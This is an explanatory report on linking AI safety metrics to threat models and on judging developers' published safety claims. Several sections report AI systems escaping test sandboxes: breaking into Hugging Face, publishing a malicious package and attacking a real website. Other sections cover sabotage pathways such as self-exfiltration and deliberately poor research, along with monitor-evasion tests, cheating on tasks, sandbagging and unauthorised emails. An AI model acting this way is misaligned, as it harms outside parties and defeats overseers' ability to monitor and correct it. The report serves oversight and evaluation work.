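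OpenAI published its criteria and explained where responsibility for persuasion would go, which is better than dropping the category without explanation. But it didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. Gradual influence on public opinion might not meet the requirement for immediate or irreversible harm, and its effects may be hard to measure. If measurability was the obstacle, better measurement could change the decision, but OpenAI didn't say what test result would change it.

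The framework's Research Categories were suitable for such a risk. They cover capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for them. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there, partly because it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, but it didn't move persuasion there. It could still study persuasion, but the framework no longer set a level at which the company had to act.

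*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework was under way. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the rewrite to models approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. It was still using the framework on 1 September, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the same rating for another model in November.

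According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec includes human agency among its five core values and says models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI also said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the document, so a rule in the Model Spec is no substitute for measuring how models influence people.

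### When models under test reached outside systems

In 2026, safety tests harmed other people's computers, an asset that the test plans should have protected. A commentary in SC Media describes several cases with different causes. In one, OpenAI models escaped their test through an unknown flaw in the software that gave them access to program packages, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

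Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. In one, a model published a malicious package in a public software registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

In another case, OpenAI was using a test environment from the testing company Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected. The target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later found that the cases its customers had disclosed came from the same problem in one test scenario.

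OpenAI's threat model had partly anticipated the escape. The 2025 framework warns that a model able to bypass sandboxing, the isolation of a program from other systems, could prevent OpenAI from tracking and reducing other risks. The framework also covers cyberattacks on outside targets, but its warning about sandboxing doesn't mention damage to an outside company during a test. A break-in at one company would also usually fall far below the framework's definition of severe harm.

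In the Irregular case, nobody had adequately checked the assumption that the environment was isolated. That assumption belongs in the record, with an owner and evidence from an attempt to connect to the outside. The threat is that a model under test reaches somebody else's computer, and a suitable metric is the number of connections that leave the permitted network. Testers should check that this number is zero before each series of runs. They also need to monitor the runs, because a clean check wouldn't rule out an unknown flaw like the one in the Hugging Face case.

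SC Media's commentator recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards. If someone finds a fault months later, the evaluator can determine which runs it affected. The commentator also recommends that contracts require evaluators to notify any customer whose tests used the faulty environment, even if another customer's test revealed the fault.

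Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the Hugging Face incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions weren't strong enough. The company described its new protections in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. According to a summary by ITHome, a Chinese technology site, OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone and keeps training environments for its most advanced models off the live internet. Even so, on 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

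### Keeping some tests without a threat

Removing every unlinked metric could make unforeseen dangers harder to find. Nobody can derive a test from a threat they haven't imagined, but a metric with no linked threat can reveal one, as the misread invoice amounts show. Yu and colleagues found only two benchmarks for unforeseen risks among the 210 they reviewed, so the field should be reluctant to discard such tests.

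This is a good reason to keep exploratory tests, but not to count them as evidence for a safety claim. OpenAI's early framework included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns", and the current Research Categories let the company study risks that it can't yet measure well, such as sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions. R-BED similarly reserves part of the monitoring budget for random audits, which the developer selects regardless of its risk ranking, so they can find problems in places it ranked as unimportant.

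Exploratory tests need limits too, or people will use the category to keep any metric they like. Each test should have an owner, a budget and a date on which someone decides whether to continue it. The invented firm might spend a tenth of its testing budget on exploratory tests, for example by letting testers send the assistant unusual documents with no particular attack in mind. If the testers find a danger, the firm should act on it immediately and add it to the threat model. The firm can't conclude much about safety if they find nothing, because nobody knows which dangers the tests would have detected.

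The objection is harder to answer when the AI system is the adversary. A capable model might find a path that neither the threat model nor an exploratory test covers, as happened with the unknown flaw in the Hugging Face case. Developers can reduce the possible damage without predicting the path by limiting what the model can reach. For example, they can keep training environments off the internet, although the September bypass shows that they also need a way to stop the model when a barrier fails.

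## Judging someone else's safety claim

Most people who rely on a safety claim, such as customers, regulators and journalists, took no part in the testing and have only the published report. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends two questions that she learned to ask of laboratory papers as a student: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support?

In Batalis's example, researchers find less of a certain protein in treated cells and conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But they measured only the amount of the protein, and the cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. Similarly, a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may be no help to someone whose experiment has failed. A sound test can still be poor evidence for a broader claim, so Batalis isn't criticising either test.

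### Six things to look for

The two questions are easier to apply when broken into smaller ones. Suppose the supplier of the invented invoice assistant claims in a published report that the assistant is "secure against email fraud" and that it resisted 99.5% of 2,000 attacks.

| Look for | Question | Invented supplier's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What is safe, and for what use? | "Secure against email fraud" in the summary, "resists hidden instructions" in the body |
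| Threat | Who could cause harm, and how? | An outsider hides instructions in an email |
| Metric | What did the testers count? | Single emails that led to a payment order |
| Threshold | What result would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer choose it beforehand? | Not given |
| Test conditions | Which version, safeguards, attacker and number of attempts? | Current version, filter on, fixed list of attacks, one attempt each |
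| Reasoning | What else must be true for the result to support the claim? | Not given |

The finance director can supply some of the missing information. If each email has a 0.5% chance of success, a fraudster who makes 20 independent attempts will succeed at least once in 9.5% of campaigns, which is below the firm's limit of 12.5%. But the supplier tested only one of the three tricks in the firm's threat model, and its simulated fraudster never changed his approach. The result supports only the narrower claim in the body of the report, so the firm should ask the supplier about the other two tricks or test them itself.

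A safety report's summary and body can state different claims, so a reader should compare them before quoting either. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary described alignment risk as "low" and the body described it as "very low".

### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes the threat easy to find because each of its main chapters covers one threat model. The four threat models are sabotage by an AI model, automated research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel chemical or biological weapons. The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

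In the sabotage chapter, the AI system is the adversary. A model that does much of the work inside an AI company or a government could tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 (actions that go against its developer's intentions) is "very low but not negligible". It applies this description both to the risk its own models add and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but gives no probability for either.

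The chapter describes eight pathways to harm. In one, the model deliberately does poor safety research; in another, it copies itself to an outside server. Four general claims support the conclusion that these pathways carry little risk:

- Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
- An assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
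- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
- Opus 4.6 is too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards.

Each step combines measurement with judgement.

| Step | What Anthropic measured | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to create dangerous goals | An earlier model rated how far each training environment might reward power-seeking; no rating exceeded 18 out of 100 | Whether the ratings are right, and whether such goals could arise in other ways |
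| The assessment found no such goals | Behaviour in simulated scenarios and early use | Whether known misbehaviour, such as sending unauthorised emails, was only eagerness to finish a task |
| The model couldn't hide them | Success at secret side tasks; audits of deliberately misaligned models | Whether the success rate is low enough, and whether audits of weaker models are a good guide |
| The model can't carry out ambitious plans | Coding and research tests; a survey of 16 staff | Whether the tests and the staff would reveal the relevant abilities |
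| Safeguards would catch an attempt | Tests of some automatic monitors | Whether the whole monitoring system works, since Anthropic didn't test it from end to end |
| Each pathway carries little risk | No direct measurement | Whether each mitigating factor is strong, moderate or weak |

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on another task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning and 16% when it could not reason in writing. Anthropic concludes that a model with a real hidden goal and similar ability would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

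That conclusion is reasonable for sabotage that requires repeated success. If attempts are independent and every failure exposes the model, it has an 18% chance of succeeding once before it is exposed, a 3% chance of succeeding twice and a 0.02% chance of succeeding five times. The conclusion is weaker for the pathway in which a model starts an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's computers, because Anthropic says that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. The company rates monitoring as only a weak mitigating factor for that pathway.

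Anthropic acknowledges that it had no clear threshold for concern and that SHADE-Arena provides no strong evidence. For future models, it says a score above 60% would clearly be a reason for concern. It would also reconsider its argument if a new method let a model cut Opus 4.6's failure rate by more than half, meaning a success rate above about 59%. These figures let an outsider check whether Anthropic responds if a later model exceeds them. But Anthropic doesn't derive them from the skill that any of the eight pathways requires.

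Another test examined whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because it hadn't managed to draw out the model's full ability.

The audits of deliberately misaligned models are more direct evidence about the assessment. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified the unusual behaviour of seven out of ten models. One of the three it missed was deliberately doing poor research. This matters because, for the pathway in which a model undermines safety research through many small failures, Anthropic relies mainly on the assessment's finding that Opus 4.6 has no inclination to do so. A single miss with an older model is weak evidence of how often the current assessment would fail, but it involved behaviour that the assessment must catch for Anthropic's argument to hold.

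Anthropic also reports mildly concerning behaviour in a business simulation that it hadn't designed as an alignment test. Its main assessment hadn't led it to expect this behaviour.

### An outside review of the same argument

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed the sabotage chapter, which Anthropic had also published separately. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion but finds several steps in the argument weak. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals, because the model may have recognised that the test scenarios were artificial. Anthropic had tried to make the tests more realistic and ran most of the important ones with and without a technique meant to suppress that recognition. METR still wanted a deeper analysis of how often the model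 recognised tests and how this changed its behaviour.

METR also found evidence of misbehaviour in its own tests. It found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and the previous model in five, though it used different software and detection methods for the two. In another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a task is far from planning a catastrophe, but METR's point is that the assessment could have missed other misbehaviour, some of it possibly worse.

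Its other main objection concerned the evidence about what the model can't do. In Anthropic's survey, none of the 16 staff members thought that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR, three of them had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first, or they may have felt pressured by the follow-up. Readers can't tell which without a description of the follow-up, and "0 of 16" makes the staff sound more unanimous than they originally were.

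Anthropic revised the chapter in response, and METR then withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic should say more clearly, preferably in a testable form, which abilities sabotage would require. The objections about test recognition remained.

An outside review can uncover facts that a careful reader of the published report would miss. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. METR also saw the five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public and found that they had little influence on its conclusions.

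The reader should also check how independent the review was. Anthropic had the power to veto publication, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. METR disclosed both facts and said it wanted future agreements to limit the developer to redacting sensitive information. It also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The published argument therefore isn't the only reason METR agreed.

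### When a model passes a threshold

The chapter on automated research shows why a reader should check the threshold as well as the score. The threat is that AI could take over most of the research in an important field, such as AI itself, and advance it fast enough to upset the balance of power. Anthropic rates the risk as very low because Opus 4.6 is far from able to do this. Yet the model scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, above the 0.6 threshold Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. On a test of speeding up code, it achieved a 427-fold improvement, above the 300-fold threshold.

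Passing these thresholds doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, and replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole field. But Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out the lower level of ability, so it relied mainly on the staff survey. Someone who read only the "very low" rating would miss this change from test results to staff opinion.

METR (2026) also reviewed this chapter and found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could greatly accelerate research, and so contribute to the threat, long before it automated all of it. A survey about replacing researchers might not detect that acceleration. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this view on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.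 METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of the changes Anthropic was expected to make and still found the support inadequate.

For biological weapons, the report cites a trial in which people spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a weapon. Those using an AI model without safeguards scored 63%, with a stated uncertainty of 13 percentage points, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The first score is 2.53 times the second, and Anthropic's threshold for requiring its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, was 2.8 times. A score of 70% would have reached that threshold, and 70% is well within the stated uncertainty, so the trial can't establish that the true uplift is below the threshold. The trial also used Claude Opus 4, which is older and less capable than Opus 4.6.

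These weaknesses matter less than they seem to, because Anthropic had already put both models under the stricter safeguards. The thresholds matter more for Claude Sonnet 4, which had only the basic safeguards. Its uplift in the trial was 1.70, against a threshold of 2.8, and it scored 0.635 on a virology test with a threshold of 0.8. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on the same test. For these tests, an outsider can see which results would have changed the decision about Sonnet 4, though the summary of results doesn't explain why Anthropic chose those thresholds. Anthropic also admits that it is hard to tell from strong test performance how much the model would help a real attacker over several months.

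### Comparison with earlier reports

Developers' reports from 2025 often gave readers less to check. OpenAI published results from four biology tests of its o3 model, which matched or outperformed human experts on three. It concluded that o3 was close to its "high" risk threshold but hadn't crossed it, and didn't explain which results would have shown that it had. Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area and published its scores on six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant.

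Test conditions were another weakness. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but a gap that large is a reason to ask how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities, which an outsider can rarely tell from the report.

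The February 2026 report partly answers these criticisms. It gives an argument for each threat, identifies weak tests and lists circumstances that would undermine its conclusions. Most of the remaining problems concern how results are linked to risk. SHADE-Arena had no threshold for the model under review, and when Opus 4.6 passed the thresholds for research ability, the conclusion depended on a survey.

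OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better on one point, because it compared the model's persuasiveness with that of human-written and human-spoken material using thresholds registered before the test. Samadi's *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (2026) examines how OpenAI turned the results into a single rating of "medium" risk. The model's text had only marginally crossed the threshold from low to medium, and its voice had stayed low. The overall rating could easily mislead someone deciding whether to use GPT-4o for spoken conversations, so readers need to know which result a rating describes, even when the developer set its thresholds in advance. Samadi recommends keeping the comparison, threshold, safeguards and remaining uncertainty visible alongside the claim.

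### Changes between one report and the next

A rating of "low" in two reports doesn't necessarily mean the same amount of risk, because the threat model may have changed between them. In February, Anthropic's sabotage threat model covered actions that could contribute to "catastrophic" outcomes. By April, in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had broadened this to "significantly harmful" outcomes.

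Anthropic published its next full risk report in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report also gave a more formal account of this threat. A formal account makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but its estimates can still be poor.

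Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met it under the old wording.

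Dropping a word as vague as "significantly" is defensible, but the new threshold also appears to be higher. An outsider who sees only "threshold not met" in two successive reports could wrongly conclude that the models' abilities had barely changed. A developer could prevent this by reporting the result against both the old and new thresholds in the first report after a change.

An outsider should also compare a report's list of threats with the dangers it discusses elsewhere. Another blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that cyberattacks had no chapter, formal risk rating or threshold of their own, although they accounted for more of the changes than any other subject. They appeared in the misalignment rating, the account of monitoring and the lists of incidents. The report therefore contained evidence about cyberattacks but no overall claim that a reader could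 check against that evidence.

Outside assessment could help with such gaps. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but hadn't done so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed four participating developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, against the same threat, that of AI agents operating without authorisation inside those companies. When an outside assessor chooses the threat, a developer has less freedom to define it in a way that suits its existing tests.

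### Safety frameworks and the law

A risk report gives a developer's conclusions about its models, while a safety framework sets out how the developer will reach such conclusions and what it will do about them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The study comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

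| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including audits | 20% | 75% |

The second row is the most relevant to linking metrics with threats. Stelling and colleagues want a company to state how much risk it will accept, choose measurable signs of danger, and specify how well its safeguards must work once a sign reaches its threshold. The company should justify each pair of thresholds with a model of how harm would come about. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that copied the best existing practices would still score only 39% in this area.

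The prospects for outside scrutiny were better, because governance had the highest attainable score, but few companies had taken advantage of this. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so their threat models are more likely to remain incomplete.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They also took their criteria from a framework that three of them helped propose, so a low score partly means that a company disagrees with their idea of good risk management. The ratings date from December 2025, before Anthropic's February report, and don't show whether that report's argument is sound.

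Some of these documents now have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

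California's SB-53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish their frameworks. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could discourage precise commitments. A promise to pause when a test score exceeds 60% is much easier to enforce than a promise to take "appropriate" action, because anyone who knows the score can tell whether the company kept its word.

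A published risk report may also use a term differently from the law. Anthropic's February report uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as SB-53 defines it, and the company says it deals with the legal requirements in separate documents. A regulator therefore can't assume that the report's finding of "very low" risk applies to catastrophic risk as SB-53 defines it.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework comes closer to addressing the outside reader's concerns. As Samadi explains, it warns that people can oversimplify metrics, game them or use them outside their intended setting. It also says that documenting the risk left after safeguards helps inform users about possible harm. The supplier of the invented invoice assistant could follow this advice by stating that its 99.5% figure applies only to hidden instructions, and that a fraudster may still succeed by sending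 a false notice of changed bank details.

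## Evidence on whether traceability improves safety claims

Someone at the invented firm has to write each row of the metric registry, check it, and update it whenever the assistant or the threat changes. That work could help people do technical tasks, reduce defects, or make safety claims more accurate. Evidence for one of these benefits doesn't establish the others. For example, a team with good trace links might fix faults quickly and still claim more than its tests support.

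### Speed and correctness

The strongest evidence concerns technical tasks. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) had 71 people redo real maintenance tasks on two software projects that others had developed. Participants had trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect problem solving rather than programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

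The 50% is a relative increase. If participants had solved four tasks in ten without links, they would have solved six in ten with them. Speed and correctness both improved, so participants didn't trade one for the other. Links probably helped because newcomers to a program spend much of their time looking for the code that implements a requirement, and a link takes them to it. An auditor reading someone else's safety report has to do a similar search, so links probably save auditors time too.

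These figures don't account for the time spent creating and maintaining the links. Suppose links cut a five-hour task by 24%, or 1.2 hours. A team that spends 60 hours on them recovers that time after 50 tasks, though the work is worthwhile sooner if the team also values the extra correct solutions. Developers who change a program every week will soon complete 50 tasks, but an auditor who reads a safety report once won't do enough tasks to recover the time.

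itemis, a company that sells traceability tools, reports that all but two participants felt the links had supported them. Such impressions are weak evidence, since the students who applied STRIDE didn't seem to realise how many threats they had missed. itemis also points out that the experiment covered only some of the uses of traceability, of which a related survey identified 29.

Trace links have to be correct as well as available. Researchers have built tools that draft a table of links for a person to correct, expecting the person to improve it. In the symposium papers edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Chitre, Hayes and colleagues report that an earlier experiment had shown this expectation to be false, and that they planned to repeat the experiment with students at two universities. An evaluator who uses a language model to draft links between metrics and threats therefore shouldn't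 assume that a human check will correct them.

### Defects

In a follow-up to the experiment, Rempel and Mäder examined 24 medium to large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing trace links enabled a given development activity, then compared this with the component's number of defects. Mäder's summary, in the same volume by Antoniol and colleagues, reports a statistically significant effect on the defect rate and concludes that traceability improves software quality. A statistically significant effect may still be too small to justify the effort of creating the links.

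Nobody assigned the links at random in these projects, so something else could explain both the links and the defects. Suppose careful teams have two defects per component, careless teams have six, and links make no difference. If careful teams link 80% of their components well, careless teams link only 20% well, and each group has the same number of components, the well-linked components will average 2.8 defects and the others 5.2. Anyone who compared the components without accounting for the teams would conclude that good links nearly halve the number of defects. The difficulty of a component could have the same effect, because complicated code is harder to link and easier to get wrong.

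Counting defects is also hard because researchers often have to connect a bug report with the code change that fixed it before they can tell which component was at fault. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) found biases even in a near-ideal set of such records, and suggested that they come from the way people develop software rather than from the researchers' methods. If half of the 20 bug reports about a component have no link to a fix, a study that relies on those links will count only ten defects. Poorly linked components would then seem to have fewer defects than they do, which would hide a benefit of traceability. If developers link some kinds of bugs more readily than others, the error could either hide or exaggerate the benefit.

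*Traceability in the Wild* (2018) describes a classifier, trained and evaluated on six open-source projects, that adds missing links between code changes and reported issues. Such a tool can make the records more complete, but its mistakes carry over into defect counts based on those records.

Together, the two studies make it plausible that trace links improve software. The experiment supports a causal conclusion about short tasks, and the comparison of projects suggests that the benefit extends to real development. Neither study examined whether claims about the software became more accurate.

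### A large company that managed without the links

*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) provides evidence on the other side. It describes a project in which researchers from Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden worked with the testing organisation of a large, anonymous telecommunications company. They wanted to study "quality inflation", a mismatch between the effort put into quality assurance and the quality of the product in use. At workshops in 2019, managers suspected that teams deliberately wrote easy test cases and put off the thorough ones. Participants also complained that managers and developers used different metrics for quality.

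The researchers derived their metrics with the Goal-Question-Metric method and needed to know which test cases belonged to which requirement. They had assumed that these links existed, but the company didn't keep any. They therefore tried to reconstruct the links from issue reports, which did name a requirement. If a report also named the code change that fixed the issue, they could use that change to find the tests, but only about 10% of the reports named one.

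The researchers then searched in the opposite direction, looking for references to issue reports in code changes made between 2016 and mid-2020, and found few. They read 50 random change descriptions and found that most were either generated by automatic tools or written by developers to record code cleanup. The researchers could explain why people found some requirements more troublesome than others, but they couldn't measure the testing effort for each requirement, so they couldn't tell how widespread quality inflation was.

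The company had thousands of developers and millions of lines of code. Despite its limited traceability, Fucci and colleagues describe its software as high-quality and its customers as satisfied. The testers' daily work required only links among requirements and between requirements and issue reports. Fucci and colleagues believe that workarounds, the organisation's structure and the software's design gave people enough understanding of the system. They conclude that academic writers may have overstated the need for traceability. However, they didn't investigate the causes, and they studied only one company, so their findings may not apply to others.

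This case is good evidence that a large software project can succeed without complete trace links. Fucci and colleagues also knew of no evidence from industry that complete links are necessary, and they cite a review of 63 papers in which only 16% of the studies evaluated traceability in an industrial setting.

The case is much less reassuring about safety claims. The company could ship its products without the links, but even with help from outside researchers, it couldn't determine whether its tests justified its confidence in the products. A company can often tolerate not knowing this because issue reports eventually reveal many ordinary faults, but a firm that has to judge an AI system before any harm occurs can't rely on those reports.

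### Missing and outdated links

Even a complete set of links goes out of date. Fucci and colleagues imagine a team that changes a shared component without knowing which of another team's documents describe it. Each change like this makes the links slightly less accurate, and after many changes somebody has to reconstruct them at considerable expense.

Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, studied 17 industrial projects through interviews of three to six hours each. He asked what people used trace links for, worked out which kinds of link those purposes required, and compared them with the kinds each project had. Every project lacked at least one kind it needed, and the average project lacked about four. Two projects also kept kinds of link that served none of the stated purposes. Rempel had no access to the projects' documents, so he couldn't check whether individual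 links were correct.

Rempel also asked 13 traceability experts to rate possible faults from 1 (minor) to 5 (major). On average, they rated a missing kind of link 4.4 and a superfluous kind 2.2. These ratings are consistent with the view that an uncovered threat is more dangerous than an unlinked metric, though they are only expert opinions about software records.

In safety-critical industries, the cost of keeping links up to date can discourage improvements to the product. Rempel describes the "Big Freeze", in which assessment and certification are so expensive that developers find it difficult to change a product once it is certified. AI developers change their models too often to work this way. If reassessing a safety record takes longer than releasing the next model, the record will always describe a model that has already been replaced.

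A firm can reduce the effort by introducing links gradually. *TracIMo* presents a method for doing this. Its developers found the method feasible with one team at a finance company, but that doesn't show that the links were worth having. Fucci and colleagues advise companies to select the links they need and to plan their upkeep like any other development task. They single out the links between requirements and test cases as important. The closest equivalents in a safety report are the links between threats and tests, so a firm with little time should maintain those first.

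### Tracing requirements to their origins

Most of this research concerns links from a requirement to code or tests. A link from a metric to a threat instead explains why anyone wanted the metric. It is more like a link from a requirement back to its origin, such as the person who asked for it or the problem it was meant to solve. For example, if a new head of IT security at the invented firm asked why the limit is 12.5% of campaigns, only a link of this kind would lead to the finance director's tolerance of $25,000 a year.

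In *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed 67 articles published between 1992 and 2020 and interviewed ten practitioners from five companies. They identified 13 uses and nine benefits of linking requirements to their origins. Seven practitioners mentioned looking up a requirement's origin to understand its context, clear up an ambiguity or judge its importance. Three mentioned recalling past decisions, and two finding someone who could answer questions.

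An auditor of safety metrics may want to know what a threshold was for, why the firm excluded dishonest employees from its threat model, and whom to ask about either. In 1992, Gotel argued that linking requirements to their origins could improve the cost and quality of software much more than linking them to later stages of development. But Krause and colleagues collected benefits that people had reported or expected, and didn't measure them. The evidence for links to origins, which most resemble a metric's link to a threat, is therefore weaker than the evidence for links to code.

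The choice of interviewees may also have made the benefits look larger. Seven of the ten were consultants, and Krause and colleagues found that consultants were more aware of the benefits than people who worked on particular projects. They suggest this is because consultants have seen many projects and because companies usually call them in after problems have occurred or for special expertise. A consultant called in to fix a project will notice a missing explanation more than a colleague who was present when the team made the decision.

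Many practitioners expect too little benefit from these links to justify the effort of recording them. They may be right about their own benefit, because the person who records a reason seldom needs to look it up. At the invented firm, the testers would do most of the work, while a later auditor or a new manager would gain from it. A firm that relies on its testers' goodwill will probably get a poor record, so whoever depends on the safety claim may have to demand the links and pay for them.

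### Safety cases in other industries

Safety guidelines for aircraft, spacecraft, cars, railways and medical devices already call for trace links, which are meant to help a developer show that it has dealt with every safety requirement. The guidelines are evidence that the bodies that issued them value traceability, but not that it makes safety claims more accurate.

Rempel cites an analysis of the traceability records that organisations submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration when seeking approval for medical devices. The organisations all tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all of their submissions had serious faults. Some links were missing, others were redundant, and many were at a level of detail that made the reason for them very hard to understand. The analysis shows that organisations can respond to a regulator's demand for links with a table that is of little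 use for checking a safety claim, though it doesn't show that the devices were unsafe.

A safety case can also do harm by giving people unjustified confidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the work on the aircraft's safety case had become a paper exercise. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

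Requiring trace links might not have changed much in the Nimrod case, because people who have already decided that a system is safe can link their evidence to that conclusion. Evaluators make the same mistake when they write a threat to fit a convenient benchmark. But the Nimrod is only one case, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. Safety cases that prevent accidents go unnoticed because there is no accident to prompt an inquiry.

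The benefit of trace links is more plausible when a system changes. In the papers edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Sahar Kokaly of General Motors describes a method that follows links from a changed part of a car's software to the parts of the safety case that depend on it, and marks those for revision. If engineers also record which changes matter for each link, they can ignore a change that only renames something. The method can't automatically find the links for a new part, which would be a serious limitation for AI agents, where the most important change may be a new tool.

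In AI evaluation, R-BED, Litmus and the method of Gekker and colleagues come closest to this kind of record, but their developers haven't tested whether people who use them make more accurate safety claims.

### From checkable code to rare harm

The results from software engineering may not apply to AI safety, because mistakes in software are easier to discover. If a wrong link sends a developer to the wrong file, the repair won't work, and the developer or a colleague will probably notice. Mäder and Egyed could count correct solutions because somebody can check the answer to a maintenance task. But if an evaluator links a metric to the wrong threat, the test still produces a number, and the evaluator may report in good faith that the system has passed.

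The safety claim itself may be impossible to check in time. To support a claim that some harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent uses in which the harm doesn't occur. The invented firm pays 6,000 invoices a year, so it could collect that much evidence about overpayments in five years. Evaluators can't use this approach for a catastrophe, because the first failure would be the harm that the claim was supposed to rule out.

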